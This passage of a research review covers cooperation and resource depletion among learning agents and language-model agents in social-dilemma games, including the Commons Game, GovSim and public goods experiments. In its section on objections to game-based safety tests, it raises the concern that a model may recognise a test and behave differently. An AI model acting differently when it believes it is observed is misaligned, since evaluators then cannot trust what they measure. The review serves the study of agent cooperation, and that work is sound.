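| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch of apples can slow its regrowth tenfold. Taking the last apple stops regrowth there until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

Each agent also has a beam like the one in Gathering, except that a single hit removes a rival for 25 steps. The agents were independent deep Q-learners with the same small networks and discount factor as those in Gathering.

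### Four measures of a group's behaviour

One agent's score reveals little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group. Suppose N agents play for T steps and agent i collects a total reward of Rᵢ. The measures, which they averaged over episodes, are:

- Efficiency, the group's reward per step: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ)
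- Sustainability, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N
- Peace, the average number of agents in play, where X is the total number of steps that agents spend removed: P = (NT − X) / T

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) also divide peace by N, which makes it a proportion between 0 and 1.

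If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, their equality, E, is 0.75. The double sum counts the difference of 20 in each direction, for a total of 40, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so E = 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent had taken all 40 apples, E would have been 0.5. The lowest possible value is 1/N, so equality figures for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

Sustainability (S) is the average time step at which agents harvest. S is about 500 if they harvest evenly for all 1,000 steps, but about 250 if they harvest evenly and strip the map by step 500.

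### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

Until about episode 900, apples were plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and picking up whatever they came across, which left the stock healthy and the total harvest near its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned not to fire the beam, since it brought no benefit while there were enough apples for everyone.

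Every agent then became so good at collecting apples that together they used up the stock by about step 500 of each episode. At the low point, the group harvested less than half as many apples as it had when the agents acted at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500. When apples are very scarce, an agent that removes a rival can take the apples the rival would have eaten. The agents learned to do this first in extreme scarcity, then when apples were increasingly plentiful. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. If each of twelve agents spent half its time removed, the stock would have to support an average of only six at once.

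A single agent on a small map improved steadily and learned an almost optimal, sustainable route, as the marginal-cost argument predicts. The groups used a different map, however, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference. Perolat and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by disabling the beam in the group game. Without it, sustainability was much lower, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. The recovery therefore depended on agents removing one another with the beam.

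The episode numbers are only a rough guide because the published caption doesn't give the number of runs averaged in the training curves. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, had asked for this number.

### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out, and kept a healthy stock of apples inside. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did.

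The marginal-cost argument explains why the owner was careful. An agent that has a patch to itself bears the whole loss when it destroys regrowth, so it has the same incentives as a lone agent. It can learn to harvest sustainably without caring about the others.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and changed the walls. Inequality was greater on maps where each region had a single entrance, which an agent could guard, than on maps with several entrances or no inner walls. The first agent to learn how to keep others out gained a large advantage. This advantage eventually faded on a map with equally productive regions, but the other agents never caught up on a map where apples grew faster in one region.

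### Schelling diagrams for tagging and harvesting

A Schelling diagram plots average payoffs against the number of agents that make a given choice, so it can show who gains from using the beam. Perolat and colleagues treated "tagger" and "non-tagger" as whole policies and measured the average return of each for every possible mix of twelve agents.

After 500 episodes of training, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were not tagging, each additional non-tagger raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. Tagging now earned an agent a higher return than not tagging, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. But the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so the agents now faced a dilemma over tagging instead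 of the earlier one over harvesting apples. (The NIPS reviewer thought the peak looked closer to six non-taggers.) Some tagging protects the stock of apples, but more than that presumably takes up more harvesting time than it saves.

Researchers have also drawn these diagrams for harvesting, with conflicting results. The last apple in a patch is a special case in the marginal-cost argument because so much regrowth depends on it. If it would have led to 60 later apples, one of twelve agents would lose 5 of them by taking it, and would do better to leave it as long as the others did too. If a rival is going to take it anyway, leaving it gains nothing, so the motive for taking it is fear, as in a Stag Hunt, rather than greed.

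The diagram Guo and colleagues drew for an open orchard in *SocialJax* fits this account. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns, typically by taking the last apple in a patch. In a very similar game, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that an agent got higher returns by defecting, however many others cooperated. The cooperators in *SocialJax* had trained on a reward shared by the whole group, while those in the other study had each kept 29% of their own reward and passed on the rest. Whether restraint can be an equilibrium may therefore depend on how the cooperators learned to manage the stock.

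### Exclusion and cooperation

The recovery in the Commons Game kept the stock alive and raised the total harvest, as one would hope cooperation would, but no agent gave anything up for the others. Perolat and colleagues themselves put "solved" in quotation marks. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

In the same kind of game, *Fairness over Equality* counts an agent as defecting if it takes the last apples or removes another agent that has not defected. By that standard, removing an over-harvester could be legitimate punishment. But the 2017 agents had no record of who had over-harvested, and they fired at a rival because it was in the way.

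Many human communities do protect a commons by limiting access to it. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, note that field research on lasting commons has found "boundary rules" that determine who may harvest. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries where fishers hold territories. People can bargain over such rules, appeal to officials and compensate those who lose out. The agents in the game could do none of this, and those that lost out had simply learned too late to exclude others.

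The agents stopped depleting the resource, but it would be less accurate to say that they learned to cooperate. Each agent could have collected more if the group had limited tagging to about half its members and taken turns at it.

### Does the recovery happen elsewhere?

Later experiments have reproduced the collapse much more consistently than the recovery. Caftory and colleagues obtained all three phases again with deep Q-learning. When they switched to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the agents over-harvested and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO may get stuck because it learns only from recent play, which contains little except greedy behaviour after a collapse. Deep Q-learning, by contrast, also replays older experience.

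However, replaying old experience is evidently not enough. Wu and Silva trained ten independent deep Q-learners that could also remove one another. Their harvest peaked early at about 67 apples each, then fell to about 50 and stayed there, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued past episode 5,000, long after the 2017 agents had begun to recover. Wu and Silva's agents could see only five squares in each direction, compared with twenty squares ahead in the original game, which may have made it harder to keep rivals away. The map could have supported much larger harvests, since agents collected over 110 apples each when a reputation system was added.

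Walls have not reliably helped either. The table shows Guo and colleagues' PPO results on three maps, both when each agent received its own reward and when all agents received the group's reward.

| Map | Return, own reward | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
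| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Agents with individual rewards did almost as badly in the rooms as in the open, even though they could have guarded the rooms with a beam. Agents may not discover how to exclude others even when the layout makes it possible.

Trial and error is sometimes enough to sustain a commons, but these results show that a designer cannot count on agents to recover by themselves after they have learned to over-harvest. This weakens the most hopeful reading of the 2017 study, which was that trial and error might be enough.

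### Group size and the speed of regrowth

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* tests the marginal-cost argument more directly. The researchers trained one PPO agent to harvest apples and then added others one at a time. With two to four agents, all five training runs maintained good harvests. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples and the harvest collapsed.

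More agents can also strip a map faster, so this result alone does not show that the incentives were responsible. The next experiment kept the number of agents at seven, so they could still strip the map, and changed only the rewards. Each agent kept a fraction s of what it earned and divided the rest equally among the others. An apple was now worth s to the agent that took it, but the lost regrowth still reduced that agent's reward by k/N, because it received part of everyone else's harvest. An agent should therefore earn more by holding back when s is below k/N. As the researchers lowered s, the harvest recovered, and in all five runs it was back at its maximum by s = 0.29.

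The simple formula predicts an earlier recovery. A collapse between four and five agents implies that k is between 4 and 5, so with seven agents, restraint should be worthwhile once s falls below roughly 0.6 or 0.7. The researchers deliberately started with agents that already over-harvested, and this learned behavior may have contributed to the delay.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) adapts a simulated fishery from a test for language models. The fishery removes most of the difficulty of moving around and finding food. The lake holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each gets 120 tons in a year. Independent Q-learners asked for more than 45 tons each on average. They emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each, whether there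 were 5 agents or 200.

A ton left in a depleted lake becomes 2 tons next month, worth 1.8 tons now at the agents' discount factor of 0.9. A lone owner would therefore gain by waiting, but each of five agents can expect only 0.36 tons, less than the ton it could take now. Exploration probably worsened the depletion, because half of the agents' choices during training were random, and a random request averaged 21 tons, slightly more than each agent's share of a full lake.

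Bharadwaj and colleagues propose Kant-Q, a method in which each agent learns only from months when everyone made the same request. Each agent then compares the results of everyone taking 10 tons with those of everyone taking 50, so it accounts for all the damage from over-harvesting, as a lone owner would. When a shared random seed made the agents explore in step, they learned to take 10 tons each and reached 120. The method depends on every agent using it, because the agents don't detect or punish defectors.

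How quickly a resource responds to use can also affect whether agents deplete it. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) models large populations of Q-learners whose payoffs depend on the state of a resource. In one version of the model, a fast-changing resource ran down before cooperation could spread. When the resource changed slowly, the agents had time to learn, and most ended up cooperating.

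### Taking turns

Danassis and colleagues studied a fishery with up to 64 agents, each of which could see only its own past actions and rewards. The agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch for a given effort rose with the stock. If x fish remain after the harvest, the next stock is

x · exp(r(1 − x/S)),

where r is the growth rate and S is the level at which an unharvested stock settles.

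The model has two thresholds for S. Below the lower one, the whole stock disappears in one step if everyone fishes at full effort. Above the higher one, the stock survives even if everyone always fishes at full effort, although it may stay so low that catches are poor. With 64 agents, a maximum effort of 1 each and r = 1, the equations give thresholds of about 32 and 51.

Danassis and colleagues then let all the agents see a repeating sequence of numbers that had nothing to do with the fish. The agents could use this signal to learn to fish at different times, or to leave the stock alone at certain points in the cycle. The signal raised their combined income by 258% on average, and they fished sustainably under a 46% wider range of conditions. Unlike the territories in the Commons Game, the signal also kept incomes fairly equal.

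## Language-model agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games

Most of the agents described so far learned a game by playing it thousands or millions of times. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to choose its moves, usually plays without such training. In each round, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules and the moves and scores from earlier rounds, and the model replies with its next move.

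The model's weights stay fixed in most of these experiments. The model can adapt during a game because its prompt contains the record of play, but it carries nothing over to the next game. Only two sets of experiments updated the weights: those in which Piche and colleagues' training made language models greedy, and those in which one model shaped another.

The earlier explanations of defection therefore don't apply directly. No gradient pushes the model towards defection as it plays, and it has no table of estimates that could get stuck. Its initial tendencies come from its training text, which includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from later training to be a helpful assistant. Its choice can also depend on the wording of the rules, the amount of history in the prompt, and whether it reasons at length before answering. It may misinterpret the payoffs, too.

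### Unforgiving and lenient players

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played ten rounds, a number stated in advance, and chose between options with neutral labels such as J and F. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0.

GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself and with a script that always cooperated. Another script defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round and then defected nine times. GPT-4 scored 90 points and the script scored 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in round 2, it would have scored 72 and the script 82, making their combined score 54 points higher.

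Self-interest alone does not explain this behaviour, since a selfish player would also have exploited the script that always cooperated. GPT-4's play looks more like grim trigger. GPT-4 started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, but it defected from the start when they told it exactly what the script would do.

GPT-4 also had trouble coordinating. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to go out together but prefer different events. Each gets nothing if they go separately. If they go together, the player who prefers that event gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 faced a script that alternated between the events, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two met in only half the rounds. Yet it could correctly predict the script's moves from round 5 onwards.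 When the prompt asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate too, and the two met in 80% of rounds. In games with 195 human participants, the same prompt improved coordination and slightly increased mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) found more lenient behaviour. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. They prompted the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, using the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and showing the last ten rounds. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history, and the models answered most kinds of question correctly at least 80% of the time.

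Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people typically are, and especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but it mostly cooperated with those that did so more than about two-thirds of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that usually defected. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated.

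This leniency could not improve a model's score, because a random opponent does not react to how it is treated. Defecting against it earns more in every round, as in the one-round game. The script that GPT-4 defected against nine times did not react either, so neither experiment shows whether a model will forgive when forgiveness would restore cooperation.

The two studies seem to conflict mainly because they tested different models. Llama 2, the model they shared, was lenient in both. In the ten-round games, it cooperated in every round, even with a constant defector, while Claude 2 defected in 80% to 90% of rounds against every opponent. Llama 3's play in the longer games was close to grim trigger, like GPT-4's.

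Game length also matters. In the 100-round games, Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into defection against a constant defector, so a ten-round game could end before a reaction this slow showed. The labels may also have contributed, since "Defect" sounds like something one shouldn't do and "Option F" does not, but neither study isolated their effect. When Akata and colleagues varied the neutral letters and the currency, GPT-4 remained unforgiving in every version except two that paid in coins.

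The amount of history in the prompt can greatly change how much an agent cooperates. When Llama 2 saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting against an opponent that always defected. With the full history, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favours positive words and has trouble using long prompts. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the opposite effect in newer models. In one of its dilemmas, GPT-OSS-120B, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 86% of the time with a short history and 9% with the longest one. In another dilemma, it cooperated fully at almost every history length. People who connect such agents decide how much history the agents see, and may unintentionally change how much they cooperate.

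### Reasoning models and free-riding

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared them with ordinary models in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven agents belonged to the same fund, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

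Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, only one of which let its members spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
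| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

The ordinary models never free-rode by this measure and contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Groups of o1-mini agents eventually stopped contributing, and o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. The prompt set no goal by design, so the differences between the models may partly reflect different assumptions about what they were supposed to maximise.

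The average contribution of o3-mini rose with the amount of reasoning, which complicates the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation. However, the figure for high effort comes from a single run, and free-riding was also most frequent at that effort level of the three. All the reasoning models in the comparison came from OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other features of that company's training.

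*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) supports the original claim with a narrower comparison. It tested groups of four players with every possible mix of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Groups that included o1 cooperated less and earned less, even when some members were GPT-4o. In related games, o1 was also less willing to punish players who broke a norm. However, both models are also from OpenAI.

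### Newer and more capable models

Experiments from 2026 do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six group games. They scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. Models trained to reason scored 0.02 higher than the others, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.11. Asking models to reason step by step made no difference. A tenfold increase in model size brought play about 0.06 closer to the best outcome for the group.

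The choice of game mattered much more. Play was close to the group's best outcome 64% of the time in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but 2.4% of the time in a public goods game and 0.5% in a common-pool game. High effort can be an equilibrium in the first game because nobody gains by slacking when all the others work hard. The other two games reward free-riding.

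The largest comparison covers 25 models from seven developers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had them play 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels. The models performed similarly in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates varied enormously:

| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
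| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning) | 39–40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

A model's developer predicted how often it cooperated better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations, while OpenAI's small models became less cooperative. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have reduced an agent's rate of cooperation from one half to about one in sixteen.

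Comparisons between small and large models need some caution because the two groups faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed scripts. The nine frontier models played only the scripts, with one trial for each combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if its opponents defect more, which could explain part of the gap between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. This cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation, because it cooperated only 2% of the time after its opponent cooperated.

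Average cooperation rates also don't show how strategies differ. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9, but in none of them in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not apply the reasoning that favors defecting in the last round.

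De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, likewise found that newer models differed in the last of 20 rounds, ranging from continued cooperation to systematic defection. The experiment compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models played against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate, each with a stated reputation and a face that reacted to each result. The older models responded even to the faces, while the newer ones relied more on the partner's actions and reputation.

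The harmony game served as a control to test whether the models understood the incentives. In this game, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. The older models still did not cooperate consistently, while the newer ones almost always did. Some of the older models' defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have had little to do with the payoffs.

Researchers can also ask a model for a complete strategy instead of one move at a time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) did this with four newer models from three companies, then turned their written strategies into programs. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

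Language-model agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an environment in which ten copies of a model needed information that other copies held. Sharing carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Perfect play completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, general ability had no clear relationship to performance.

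Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15%, so its main problem was failing to share. The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but fell from 50% to 17% of perfect play when the requests became automatic. The automated requests may themselves have changed how it behaved.

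In these results, capability has no consistent effect on cooperation. The effect depends on the game, the partner and the developer's training. Newer models seem better at recognising which choice gives them the higher payoff, which helps in a harmony game but can lead to defection in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone choosing an agent may therefore be unable to predict its behaviour in the tenth and last round reliably from its cooperation rate in the first nine.

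### Objections to judging safety from games

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games is weak evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

Her first criticism is that the games are too simple. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has two moves and knows the payoff for every combination, while the parties to a real negotiation have to work out what their options are. But in more realistic scenarios, a poor result could reflect weak reasoning instead of unwillingness to cooperate.

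The models are also sensitive to framing, so their results can partly reflect the wording of an experiment even when the payoffs stay the same. GPT-4's response to coins is a small example, and the effect of a longer history on Llama 2 is a much larger one.

A related problem is that training data contains many discussions of these games. The version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is especially well known, and a model could recognise it from the numbers even if the moves have neutral labels. Gemini 3 Pro might have defected in the last round because it worked out the incentives or because it recalled the textbook answer. Its defection would be good evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations only if it worked out the incentives.

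Another objection is that a model bad at pursuing its own interests may cooperate by mistake, when defecting would serve those interests better. Tilli warns that such cooperation is falsely reassuring because it could disappear as models improve. This objection was strong for the early experiments but is weaker for the newest models, which almost always cooperated in the harmony game and sometimes defected exactly when retaliation became impossible.

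Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tilli thinks the risk is especially high when the scenario looks nothing like the model's normal work, as with most matrix games. Better reasoning does not prevent this and may make it worse. The experiments described above measured what the models chose, so we cannot tell from them whether the models would have chosen the same outside a test.

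Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead, such as how much an agent discounts later rewards, whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself, whether it prefers to finish ahead of others, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would then study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure how strongly a given agent has it. As an example of the first kind of research, she cites GovSim, a simulation in which agents managed shared resources better after considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

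Testing one property with many different tasks makes the result less dependent on a particular wording. Some of those tasks may also be harder to recognise as tests. Two experiments described earlier work similarly. Akata and colleagues separated GPT-4's ability to predict its partner from its use of the prediction, and Yadav and colleagues separated sharing from competence. Both teams learned more about the cause of a failure than they could have from a cooperation rate.

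The proposal has its own difficulty because properties interact. An agent that keeps its commitments may be a good partner or an easy victim, depending on how well it judges whom to trust. Tilli acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property could undermine the analysis, so she still uses simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome.

### Whether games predict teamwork

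Kumar and colleagues tested whether behaviour in games carries over to other work. After the 41 models had played the six games, they were put in teams to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data, modelling, evaluation and writing. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was complete. The datasets were synthetic, so the correct findings were known.

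The researchers ran about 17,400 of these projects. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers then estimated how each score varied with the models' behaviour in the games, controlling for model size, reasoning training and three standard benchmarks. The table shows the estimated change in score when a model's game measure is one standard deviation higher and the other variables are the same.

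| Game and behaviour measured | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's return | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contributions towards avoiding a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units withdrawn from a shared pool to improve a team's product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
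| Common pool with fines: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to the agent's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Behaviour in the games clearly provides some information that the benchmarks do not, but more cooperative models don't necessarily make better teams. Models that contributed more in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate, by only about two points out of 100, but less complete.

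The O-Ring result is the most consistent and the hardest to interpret. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models that withdraw from joint work perform worse. But in this game, an agent's withdrawal is its contribution to its team's product. Each team must produce at least 50. Each team produces about 54 if all ten agents withdraw 6 units each, but only about 23 if they withdraw 5. Withdrawing more helps up to 6 units and is wasteful beyond that, so a higher average withdrawal could mean more cooperation or more waste.

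The two common-pool measures come from almost the same game, yet they have large and opposite associations with quality. This often happens when a regression includes two predictors that rise and fall together, so the individual figures should not be read as separate effects. If a model took one standard deviation more in both versions, the two estimates would nearly cancel, leaving a rise in quality of about 0.13.

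The projects also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 41 models have only one set of game scores each. The analysis uses eleven characteristics of each model to explain the results. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so it treats repeated projects by the same model as more independent than they are, and the stated uncertainty is probably too small. Kumar and colleagues claim a predictive association, not a causal one, because some unmeasured ability could improve both game play and reports.

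Prompting agents to think about what the others believed and wanted brought their play in the games closer to the group's best outcome. This improvement only partly carried over to the science projects, where the same kind of prompt slightly improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The study partly answers Tilli's objection that games are too simple to be informative about realistic work. It also resembles her alternative, since it relates several behaviours to an outcome instead of adding them into a single cooperation score. A developer could use the games for screening, because one run of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project. The developer would first need to establish which behaviours help in their workflow, since the signs in the table often change from one outcome to another.

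The study does not answer her objection about test recognition, because the science projects were simulations too. It also leaves her concern about conflicting interests largely unaddressed, since all the agents in a project were copies of one model and had the same report to finish. Agents that work for different companies may each gain by spending more of a shared budget on their own tasks, and the study did not test whether game scores predict what those agents would do.

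## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

In a public goods game, agents know from the rules what each contribution costs and returns. Agents that share a fishery have to work out how much they can catch without depleting the stock, and that amount changes as the stock does. If they empty the lake, they may be selfish, they may have miscalculated, or they may have expected another agent to empty it first. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, and much of the research on language models in this situation builds on it.

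### The GovSim fishery

Five copies of one model play fishers on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The prompt explains the rules and asks each agent to maximise its own income over many months. It doesn't tell the agents to cooperate or say when the run will end. Each month has four steps:

1. **Harvest.** Each agent privately chooses a catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
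2. **Discussion.** The program announces what everyone caught, and the agents talk in a group chat.
3. **Regrowth.** The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.
4. **Collapse.** If the stock has fallen below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the next month begins, up to a maximum of twelve.

If the lake holds h tons and the group takes H, next month's stock is 2(h − H), capped at 100 tons. The stock does not shrink as long as the group takes no more than half of it. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 10 tons per agent every month, or 120 tons each over the year. The table shows what happens if each agent tries to take 12 tons a month.

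| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Left after the harvest | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 (the agents want 60) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with about 32 tons. Even 11 tons each a month would empty the lake in month four, because the safe catch shrinks along with the stock. But the agents can recover from an early mistake if they notice it. After one month at 12 tons each, a month at 6 tons each refills the lake.

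### Survival rates

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the fishery, a pasture that shepherds share, and a river that factory owners pollute. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve months.

| Model (2024) | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
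| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

None of the other models lasted twelve months in any run. With most of them, the agents used up the resource in the first month, before they had spoken to each other, and got 20 tons each. The Q-learners that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on an adapted version of the fishery did exactly as badly.

GPT-4-turbo always succeeded in the fishing scenario and never in the sheep-grazing one, although both used the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only one quantity, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. Whatever the reason, a model's survival rate in one setting is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

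These results are for 2024 models, and some later ones do better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months and collected 119 of the possible 120 tons per agent. But newer models still fail in a harder version. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings drops out. A full lake yields 50 units a round and the group needs only 35, yet 72.5% of groups lasted twelve rounds. When the lake's capacity declined until supply barely covered the group's needs, 20% did. Because the rules differ, these rates cannot be compared directly with those from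 2024.

### Conversation and the universalisation prompt

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points, but average survival time fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance. In the fishery, GPT-4o's excessive catches rose from under 1% to 32%, but the fish stock lasted twelve months either way. In the pollution setting, GPT-4o's average survival time dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4. Discussion clearly restrains the agents, but the evidence that it preserves the resource is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

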